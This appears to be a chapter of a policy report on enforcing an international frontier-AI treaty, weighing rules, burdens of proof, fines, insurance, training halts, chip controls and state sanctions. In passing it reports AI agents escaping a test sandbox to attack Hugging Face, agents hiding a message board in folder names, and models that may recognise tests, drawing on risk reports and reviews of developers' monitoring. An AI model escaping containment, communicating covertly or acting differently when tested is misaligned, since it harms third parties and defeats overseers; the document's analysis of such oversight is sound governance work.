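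A ban on AI breaking into other people's computers would have covered the Hugging Face attack without anyone having to prove what OpenAI's managers were thinking. But it would have applied only after the damage was done. A rule against running hacking tests on machines that can reach the internet could have applied as soon as the sandbox failed. It would also have covered Anthropic's misconfigured tests, which nobody intended to connect to the internet.

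Fixed rules fail mainly against dangers their writers did not foresee. The agents built their July message board by putting messages in folder names, and it is hard to imagine a treaty negotiator banning that in advance. A developer can also stay just within the rules while taking a risk any expert would consider absurd.

### A developer's own promises

Another approach is to punish developers who break their own safety frameworks, as California can under SB 53. This makes proof easier because the developer has already written down both the danger and the precaution. For example, a company whose framework discusses models escaping can't plausibly claim that it didn't foresee the risk.

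Holding developers to their own promises works poorly when they promise little, and developers can also rewrite their promises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good scientific reasons for such changes, but an official would need to check that it hadn't moved a threshold just before a model crossed it.

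Even when a threshold is fixed, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

California accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies. But SB 53 frameworks cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack did not cause harm on that scale, which may explain why the state relied on much older laws.

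### Judging each case

A general ban on reckless AI development could cover the folder names, the restart on 7 July and whatever agents do next. It would also apply to a developer with an empty safety framework. But developers could not be sure beforehand how much testing was enough, and judges who know that an attack happened may overestimate how foreseeable it was.

National courts clarify vague standards through precedent. An international body would start with no precedents, and its first cases might involve leading companies from its most powerful members. The body would therefore do better to use fixed rules for routine duties, such as declaring a training run or isolating a hacking test, and keep the charge of recklessness for serious cases with good documentary evidence.

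### Proof before anything goes wrong

The Hugging Face attack left logs and a victim as evidence. But an enforcement body would ideally stop a reckless project before it hurt anyone, so it would have to prove a risk that had not yet caused harm.

Anthropic's report of August 2026 shows how difficult this is. It uses eight main claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic argues, for example, that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. It also acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

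Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

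On these findings, nobody could fairly call Anthropic reckless in July 2026, because the risk was not substantial. But if a later model is much more capable and the safeguards stay the same, the main reason for thinking the risk low will no longer hold, and an official who relied on a year-old verdict could approve a dangerous project.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If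 experts can interpret the same data differently in good faith, a prosecutor will struggle to show that a developer who chose the optimistic interpretation consciously disregarded a risk.

Outside reviews can still help to prove recklessness later, because a developer that reads one, changes nothing and trains a much stronger model cannot claim that it wasn't warned. One such review, METR (2026), found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

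### The incentive not to test

Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It discovered the fourth only while collecting records for METR, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose, and if the law punishes only known risks, it would also be safer from prosecution.

Suppose a test costs Larkfield $2 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a dangerous flaw that would cost $100 million to fix. Testing and fixing would cost $12 million on average. Suppose also that a flawed model has a 20% chance of causing harm that investigators trace to Larkfield, and that the penalty for negligence is $50 million. If Larkfield skips the test, its expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $1 million, so Larkfield saves money by not testing. A higher penalty for recklessness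 doesn't help, because Larkfield would not know about the flaw unless it ran the test.

Under the Model Penal Code, people who are aware of a high probability that something is true generally count as knowing it, so a manager can't claim ignorance by refusing to open an engineer's report. This rule covers a developer who suspects a particular flaw, but not one who simply does less testing.

**Mandatory tests** deal with that developer more directly. A registry could list the tests required for each model, which would make a missing result easy to notice. If Larkfield faced a certain $20 million penalty for skipping the test, skipping would cost $21 million on average and testing would be cheaper. A company could still run the test badly, so outsiders would have to check the test's quality. Tests also carry risks, as the Hugging Face attack showed. A body that required every developer to run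 hacking tests would need strict rules on isolating those tests.

**Protected incident reports** would make it safer for developers to admit problems. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An AI body could promise not to use a report filed promptly as evidence against the developer who filed it. Investigators could still use the underlying logs, and the protection would not cover a developer who carried on without fixing the problem. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have safely reported the internet access in May, but it would still have had to justify restarting the tests in July.

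**Putting the burden of proof on developers** would give them a reason to investigate their projects' risks. Chemical regulation shows the difference this makes. Under the original US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, regulators needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before they could demand tests, but that evidence usually had to come from tests. After almost three decades, they had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when they began their reviews. The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, instead requires manufacturers to supply safety data before they can sell most chemicals.

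Whether an AI project would be judged reckless depends on how much its developer would have to prove. If Anthropic had to confidently rule out misalignment, METR's review suggests that it would fail, and probably no other frontier developer would pass either. The requirement would then amount to a ban on frontier training. If Anthropic only had to show that the risk was probably low, it might have passed in July 2026 because its models' abilities were limited, but it would need better evidence for a more capable model.

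The burden of proof should also depend on whether the body is licensing a project or punishing someone. Drug companies and aircraft makers have to prove their products are safe enough before they can sell them. Convicting a company because it couldn't prove its innocence would be much harder to defend. An AI body could therefore refuse Larkfield a licence because the company's evidence of safety was weak, but the body would have to prove recklessness before punishing anyone for it.

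## Which penalties could stop a company?

An enforcement body that can prove violations still needs penalties that make companies prefer to obey. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) set out the economic theory behind most work on this problem, which assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from breaking it than from using their time and money elsewhere.

### How large would a fine have to be?

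Becker writes what an offender can expect from an offence as:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the income from the offence, f is the fine, p is the chance of conviction, and U measures how much the offender values money. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this simplifies to Y − pf. Breaking the rule therefore pays whenever

gain > chance of being fined × fine

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical company with 50,000 chips, could earn an extra $10 billion by skipping its safety tests and releasing a model before its rivals. If it has a 50% chance of being caught and fined, the fine must be at least $20 billion to remove the expected gain. If the chance is 10%, the fine must be at least $100 billion.

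Current fines are far lower. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. If the chance of being fined were 50%, that would deter only violations worth less than $500,000. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for those three months was $17 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum for Alphabet, which Christoph put at more than €9 billion, is in the right range, but it would cancel a $10 billion gain only if a fine were almost certain.

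Becker notes that people with experience of the courts commonly think the chance of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the punishment, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. Better inspections would at least make the necessary fines more realistic. Raising the chance of a fine from 10% to 50% cuts the fine needed to deter Larkfield from $100 billion to $20 billion. But no fine is likely to deter a developer who expects the winner of the AI race to earn trillions.

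### When the company can't pay

A fine can't take more than the company has. Lawyers call people or companies "judgment-proof" if they can't pay all they owe for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk or spend too little on safety.

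Suppose Larkfield has $5 billion in assets, and its model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. A $100 million safeguard would halve that chance, saving society $5 billion on average, fifty times its cost. But Larkfield can't lose more than its assets, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million. Larkfield therefore wouldn't buy it.

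Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a careful company owes nothing, than under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. Suppose the safeguard cost only $40 million and a court would consider Larkfield negligent without it. Under strict liability, Larkfield still wouldn't buy it, because it would save the company only $25 million. Larkfield would buy it under a negligence rule, because avoiding all liability is worth 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. If the safeguard cost $100 million, Larkfield wouldn't buy it under either rule.

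Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies this to AI. If an AI system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the developer has no financial reason to limit any further harm. Anthropic's quarterly revenue is less than 2% of $1 trillion.

Fines and damages also come after the harm, so they can deter a company only if its managers expect to pay them.

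### Damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. The proposal relies on punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation to punish and deter.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each victim therefore receives another $20 million in punitive damages, which makes the developer pay for the larger risk while it still has the money.

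American courts would resist this. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most cases of AI harm. He also acknowledges that judges dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change the recklessness requirement.

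The 0.2% estimate is harder to defend. If the true chance were a thousand times smaller, the right award would be $2 million, and experts could honestly disagree by that much. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Punitive damages also face the judgment-proof problem if the risk is large enough. If the chance were 2%, the award would be $20 billion, four times Larkfield's assets.

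Weil was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who thought liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. They doubted that it could deal with very large harms, worried that strict liability would discourage innovation, and thought court-made law might develop too slowly. They also feared that some developers would irrationally take the risk despite the liability. Weil agrees that legislatures should set the rules early, but argues that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas a negligence rule requires only established ones.

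The proposal works only if near misses happen before a catastrophe. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a defender of the idea concedes that developers might concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little about the large risk. Weil also accepts that liability does not stop companies from moving abroad. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's court judgments would help, but Weil doubts it is feasible.

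### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer who could neither find an affordable policy nor persuade investors to put up enough money instead could not release the model. Insurance would therefore work rather like a licence issued by an insurance company. Weil's earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would apply the requirement to training as well, so it would also cover models that harm someone during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

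Insurance makes companies safer only if insurers can see how careful the companies are. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company whose premium reflects its precautions takes the right amount of care. If the insurer can't observe the precautions, the company takes no care, because it pays the same premium whatever it does. Real companies have reputations to protect, so their drop in care would be smaller. A registry with verified test results would give insurers some of the information they need.

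No insurer could pay out $1 trillion, so any real policy would have a limit. With a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, full cover would cost at least $2 billion, while a policy that paid at most $10 billion would cost only about $20 million. Larkfield would then be paying for one hundredth of the expected harm. The United States accepted a similar gap for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires insurance but limits the operators' liability. Weil's critics suggested this law as a model for AI, but Weil rejects it because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, as regulators know how to do for nuclear plants.

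A simpler rule would require every developer to own a minimum amount of money or property. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude people who should be allowed to take part. A careful start-up might fail the test while a careless but rich company passed. Courts could instead hold a company's owners liable, which would help if Larkfield were a thinly funded subsidiary of a much richer firm. But companies try to escape such rules. In 1990, as soon as it became clear that a new US law would in effect remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and oil companies began rearranging their business to reduce what they could lose.

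### Penalties that act before the harm

Shavell also considers safety regulation and criminal punishment, and suggests combining remedies because each is imperfect. An AI enforcement body could use several penalties that don't depend on a company's ability to pay for a disaster.

| Penalty | Who has to cooperate | How fast it works | How a company could dodge it abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a licence | The licensing government, and others that honour its decision | Days | Get a licence from a laxer government |
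| Halting a training run | Whoever operates the data centre | Under a minute to hours after the order | Copy the partly trained model and resume elsewhere |
| Cutting off cloud service | All large cloud companies | Hours or days | Rent from a provider outside the scheme |
| Refusing new chips | Chip makers, dealers and customs officers | Months or years | Buy through a shell company or a smuggler |
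| Banning unregistered models | Governments of the main markets, app stores and business customers | Days or weeks after discovery | Sell in other countries, or use the model in-house |
| Prosecuting executives | Prosecutors, courts and countries that extradite | Years, though fear of prison can work earlier | Stay in a country that refuses extradition |

### Suspending a licence

A suspension can cost a company far more than a fine. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in five months, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The American ban lasted 20 months, and the groundings cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay a criminal fine of $244 million, about an eightieth as much.

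Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a suspension of all its sales would cost it far more than New York's maximum fine on the first morning, and $20 billion in revenue after 108 days. It would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, as the sudden loss of Anthropic's Fable model did in June 2026, so a government might hesitate to suspend a company that hospitals or its own ministries depend on.

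Suspending a company's sales licence does not stop it from training models. Larkfield could keep working on its next model and hope to get the licence back before it needed customers. The international body would also need the power to require a licence for training or to halt a training run.

A suspension is harder to escape by moving abroad if other governments honour it. China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did, so a lenient US regulator could not have kept the aircraft flying worldwide.

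### Halting a training run

A halt order requires whoever runs the machines to stop them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system, used for the company's own research, that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It covers jobs in which a model produces output, including the tasks that models practise on during training. OpenAI designed it so that output also stops if the system itself fails.

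The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered the attack about eight weeks after the first warning sign. An outside authority would add more delay, because it would need to receive the evidence and then contact someone at OpenAI who could give the command. Its order would also have to cover stages of training in which the model produces no output.

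A halt's main advantage is that the authority can reverse it, and the developer can then resume from its last saved copy of the model. At $2 per chip-hour, a mistaken ten-day halt would waste about $24 million of Larkfield's computing time. That is a substantial loss, but a tiny fraction of what a ten-day ban on sales would cost Anthropic. An official can therefore order a halt on weaker evidence than a fine or a prosecution would need.

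Larkfield might pretend to obey, but inspectors could check its power meter. If Larkfield refused outright, the government could order the data centre's owner or the electricity company to switch off the supply.

Larkfield could also send a copy of the half-trained model abroad within hours, but it would need another 50,000 chips and about 70 MW of power to continue training at the same speed. Getting these could take a year or more unless it had already prepared a second site. An order should therefore cover the saved copies as well as the original run, and data centres in other member countries should refuse to resume the training.

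A rule can also stop a run without anyone giving an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If a registry made this compulsory, Larkfield would have to stop any run with missing documents and persuade an official to let it restart.

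### Cutting off chips and cloud services

A company that rents its computing power is easy to cut off, because the cloud provider can close its account. But the company could open accounts elsewhere under other names, so providers would need to share customer records and a list of banned companies.

Refusing to sell more chips to a company that already owns 50,000 works slowly. Larkfield could finish its current run and several more before it fell behind rivals with newer hardware. If chips had the built-in allowances that Ansari describes, an authority could stop chips that had already been sold by refusing to renew their allowances, but no such chips exist yet.

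The American case against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, shows that a supply ban can stop a company. In 2017 ZTE paid almost $900 million for illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. A year later, the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred American companies from supplying it. Within four weeks, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then intervened on its behalf, and the department lifted the ban in July 2018, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion and agreed to replace its board. The ban threatened ZTE's survival, which the first fine had not, but keeping it in place depended on the president's support.

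A similar measure has done less to stop the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. In January 2025 the United States put the company on a trade blacklist, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. Zhipu has kept releasing models, including GLM 5.3, the downloadable model that built working attacks on Firefox. Zhipu could turn to Chinese suppliers, whereas ZTE depended on American parts that it could not quickly replace.

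### Banning unregistered models

Under the ban that Hadfield and colleagues propose, app stores, cloud companies and business customers would check the registry before they offered or bought a model. Many people would therefore help enforce the rules, and most of them have something to lose by breaking the law.

Excluding a company from a market can make it change its product, but is less effective when people can download its models, as two Italian cases show. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy information and age checks, and restored the service about four weeks later. In January 2025 the regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its use of personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered a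 block, but Italians could still download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers.

The threat of a ban deters a company in proportion to its sales in the countries that would impose it. If those countries would supply 60% of Larkfield's $10 billion gain, a ban would still leave Larkfield with $4 billion. A ban would not affect a laboratory that used its model only for its own research, and countries could not use one to recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

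### Prosecuting executives

A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but its executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. Shavell suggests that fear of imprisonment could deter people who would take too little care if they risked losing only their assets, though he notes that such punishments are costly to impose.

A registry could require a named executive to sign each declaration and make it a crime to knowingly sign a false one. Since 2002, American law has similarly required chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years in prison. But convictions are not easy to get. The first chief executive tried under this law, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. An AI executive could use the same defence unless the law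 required signatories to review the evidence first.

An executive can also avoid trial abroad by staying at home. The FBI arrested Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, at an airport in Miami, and in 2017 an American court sentenced him to seven years in prison for his part in the company's cheating on diesel emissions tests. Prosecutors also charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he remained in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. An AI treaty could require each member to extradite suspects or try them itself, as many treaties on terrorism and hijacking do.

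### A register whose fines went unused

All these penalties depend on officials who are willing to use them. In the United States, sponsors of many clinical trials must publish the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. Congress passed the law in 2007, and detailed rules took effect ten years later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

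In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole register in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due. They left out trials whose status was unclear, to avoid accusing anyone wrongly. Sponsors had reported 1,722 trials (40.9%) on time. Including late reports, they had reported 63.8%, which left 1,523 trials without results. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

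DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but they found no record of any fine or other enforcement under the new rules. The FDA told them that it aimed for voluntary compliance. In Becker's terms, sponsors were very likely to be caught, since anyone could look up an overdue trial, but they had almost no chance of being fined. The expected penalty was therefore close to zero, even though the potential fines were huge.

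The FDA has since become more active, but still seems reluctant to fine anyone. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight recipients and no fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency refused a petition asking it to start imposing fines, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, by the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), counts 232 of these warnings since 2013.

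On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It said that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be subject to the reporting requirement still had no results on the register (FDA, 2026). The figure in 2019 was 36.2%, but trials were selected differently for the two analyses, so the improvement may not be real. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more noncompliance letters in October.

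These figures don't show how many more sponsors would have reported if the FDA had fined the first hundred offenders. Wicks and Clissold say that most failures they see come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible, and fines may do little about those. UAEM, the campaign group behind the petition, says that the few formal notices were highly successful in getting sponsors to report. Far fewer organisations train frontier models than run clinical trials, so an AI registry could send such a notice to every developer that missed a deadline.

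The registry could also make the penalty for an uncorrected violation automatic. The FDA gives sponsors 30 days to correct a violation after a formal notice, but an official must then decide whether to fine them. If an AI developer's registration instead lapsed when it missed a 30-day deadline, cloud companies and customers would have to stop dealing with it unless an official signed an exemption.

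## Which penalties could move a state?

An international body can rarely punish a company directly. It usually has to ask the company's government to act, and the government may refuse because it wants the project to succeed or is running the project itself. If it refuses, the body needs a penalty that works on the government.

### Help or punishment?

Some scholars doubt that punishing governments does much good. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. More often, they fall short because the treaty is unclear, they lack the money or expertise to comply, or the necessary changes take time. For example, four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical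 help to report.

Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. They would rather give governments clearer rules, more help and a way to settle disputes. They also accept some violations, much as police tolerate driving slightly over the speed limit.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that governments may obey most treaties only because they sign easy ones. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to simpler music. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A deeper treaty usually gives members more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger penalty.

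They illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. The countries agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other suspends the deal for a while. Threatening to suspend it for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut. But even a threat to suspend it forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because beyond that point cheating pays. In simplified form, a country obeys if

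gain from cheating ≤ value of the treaty per period × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …)

The 0.95 means that a country values a benefit in the next period 5% less than the same benefit now. The series adds up to 19, so the threat of losing the treaty forever deters a country from cheating only if it would gain less than 19 times what the treaty is worth to it in one period.

Downs and colleagues find that many arms treaties were shallow. SALT II, for example, would have let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, required much more, and members often broke it. One Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were almost 3,000 tons over the limit. Some later treaties, such as START, made deep cuts without penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that these looked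 deeper than they were because the Soviet system was collapsing, which is plausible but hard to test.

For frontier AI, whether to help or punish a state depends on the rule it breaks. A small country that files its registry entries late probably needs trained staff, and punishing it would achieve little. A limit on training demands far more of states. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a thousandth of the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra, and a government that secretly ignored it could gain a large military lead. Downs and colleagues are more convincing about this kind of rule. Chayes and Chayes, who partly agree with them, expect stricter compliance with security treaties and note that American pressure made South Korea and Taiwan give up plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel in the 1970s.

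Suspending a treaty hurts a cheating state only if that state still needs the other members afterwards. Unlike in the tariff example, a state that cheats on an AI treaty might not. If a secret training run gave one government a decisive advantage, the others might have no later chance to punish it.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol used trade to penalise countries that stayed out. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-members. A non-member could keep trading if the members decided it was obeying the same limits.

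South Korea is the best evidence that the Montreal Protocol's trade measures worked. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), Korean factories made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52% a year later, so South Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. But the protocol allowed members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals, and South Korea, which had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, joined in 1992.

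India and China held out despite the threat of a trade ban until richer countries agreed to help pay for the change. Once India and China joined, the countries still outside had few markets left. The OECD concludes that the trade ban and the money worked together and that nobody can separate their effects.

Downs and colleagues consider the protocol shallow. They cite economists who found that it mostly formalised cuts producers were already prepared to make. South Korea's growing production is some evidence against this, but substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be cheaper than industry had feared. A government that gives up frontier training has no such substitute.

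An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members by having members refuse to sell chips to outsiders or buy their AI services. Banning goods designed with an unregistered model would be much harder. The Montreal members decided in 1993 that a similar ban was not feasible, because a circuit board cleaned with a banned chemical looks like any other. The trade ban also did nothing about cheating by members. It didn't apply when factories in China, a member, made the banned gas CFC-11.

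### Grey-listing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a grey list of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses in their controls. The list doesn't oblige anyone to stop doing business with these countries, but banks often reduce their dealings there because customers in a listed country cost more to check and carry more legal risk.

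*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates how listing affected capital inflows in 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Weak institutions can both get a country listed and put investors off, so a simple comparison would mislead. The paper therefore controls for other influences, such as economic growth and global interest rates, using lasso, a machine-learning method that picks out the important variables from a large set. It finds that listing reduced inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. At that rate, a country that produces $100 billion a quarter would lose $7.6 billion of inflows in that quarter.

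A newer paper, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), estimates a much smaller fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from earlier reactions, since investors can often see a listing coming. Their figure leaves out some of the damage, so the full cost may lie between the two estimates. They also found that only 40–70% of the lost money returned after a country left the list, so the penalty partly continues after the country has done what FATF asked.

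These studies measure how much listing hurts a country, not whether it reduces money laundering. But the threat of listing seems to influence governments. FATF listed the United Arab Emirates, now a major site for AI data centres, in March 2022. The country increased its investigations and fines, and FATF removed it two years later.

An AI body could publish a similar list of countries that fail to supervise their developers. Banks, insurers and cloud companies could then react within weeks, without governments having to agree on sanctions. The penalty would be weakest against the countries that matter most. Lagarda and Verastegui found the effect concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and Kida and Paetzold left China out of their study partly because of its size. Politics can also keep a powerful country off the list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over its invasion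 of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it over the next two years despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

### North Korea, Iran and the veto

When Kida and Paetzold wrote, only North Korea and Iran were on FATF's harsher blacklist. Both had also faced sanctions ordered by the UN Security Council, the strongest lawful penalty in the international system. The IAEA's board can report to the Council a country that breaks its nuclear commitments, and the Council can require every UN member to restrict trade with that country. An AI body could have the same right to report countries to the Council.

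The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003, a month after the country announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned most of the country's exports, which fell by about 86% the following year, according to South Korea's central bank, but North Korea kept its weapons. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations.

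Sanctions had more effect on Iran. The Council began imposing them in December 2006. In 2012 the United States and the European Union also targeted Iran's oil sales and banks, and its oil exports fell by about half. In 2015 Iran agreed to give up about 98% of its enriched uranium, remove two thirds of its centrifuges and accept wider inspections. Sanctions don't explain the whole agreement, because Iranians had elected a president who favoured talks in 2013, and the United States had dropped its demand for an end to all enrichment.

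The agreement then failed because Iran lost its reward for complying. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions, even though inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. A penalty gives a government a reason to obey only if the government expects obeying to end the penalty.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure, known as snapback, that stopped a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. Any participant could complain of a serious violation, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, so one such member was enough to restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. The sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China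 refused to recognise them.

An AI treaty could include a snapback clause for most countries. The clause would be far harder to use against the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, because they would have to approve sanctions on themselves in advance. Without it, any of them can veto sanctions on itself or an ally. The UN Charter requires countries to abstain from some votes on their own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions.

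Referral is also slow. More than three and a half years passed between the IAEA's report on North Korea and the first sanctions, while Larkfield, the hypothetical company with 50,000 chips, needs only 100 days for its training run.

### Withholding chips

A ban on chips affects an AI project more directly than a ban on coal or oil does. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of the best AI chips and many of the tools for making them. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted exports of chipmaking tools too. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell those machines to China.

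These controls have helped keep China's share of the world's new AI compute to about 10%, even though smugglers evade them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

Chinese chips have replaced only part of the missing imports. Even if Huawei made the equivalent of 400,000 H100s a year, it would need seven years to match the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China can already use.

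The controls have done less to hold back China's best models. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) cites critics who thought the two countries' AI capabilities were probably only months apart. Chinese developers have found more efficient training methods, and they need only part of the country's chips for any one run. At the H100 speed used for Larkfield, 300,000 chips would take 96 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, about the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. That many chips is roughly a tenth of China's supply, though the supply is spread over many companies and some of it is abroad.

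If a complete ban stopped all new chips from reaching China, the country could still perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days by devoting its whole supply of chips to one training run. The largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate developers elsewhere would pass that level in about a year and a half. China would fall behind, but it could keep repeating today's largest runs. A chip ban can therefore make a government less competitive without stopping a reckless project that already has its chips.

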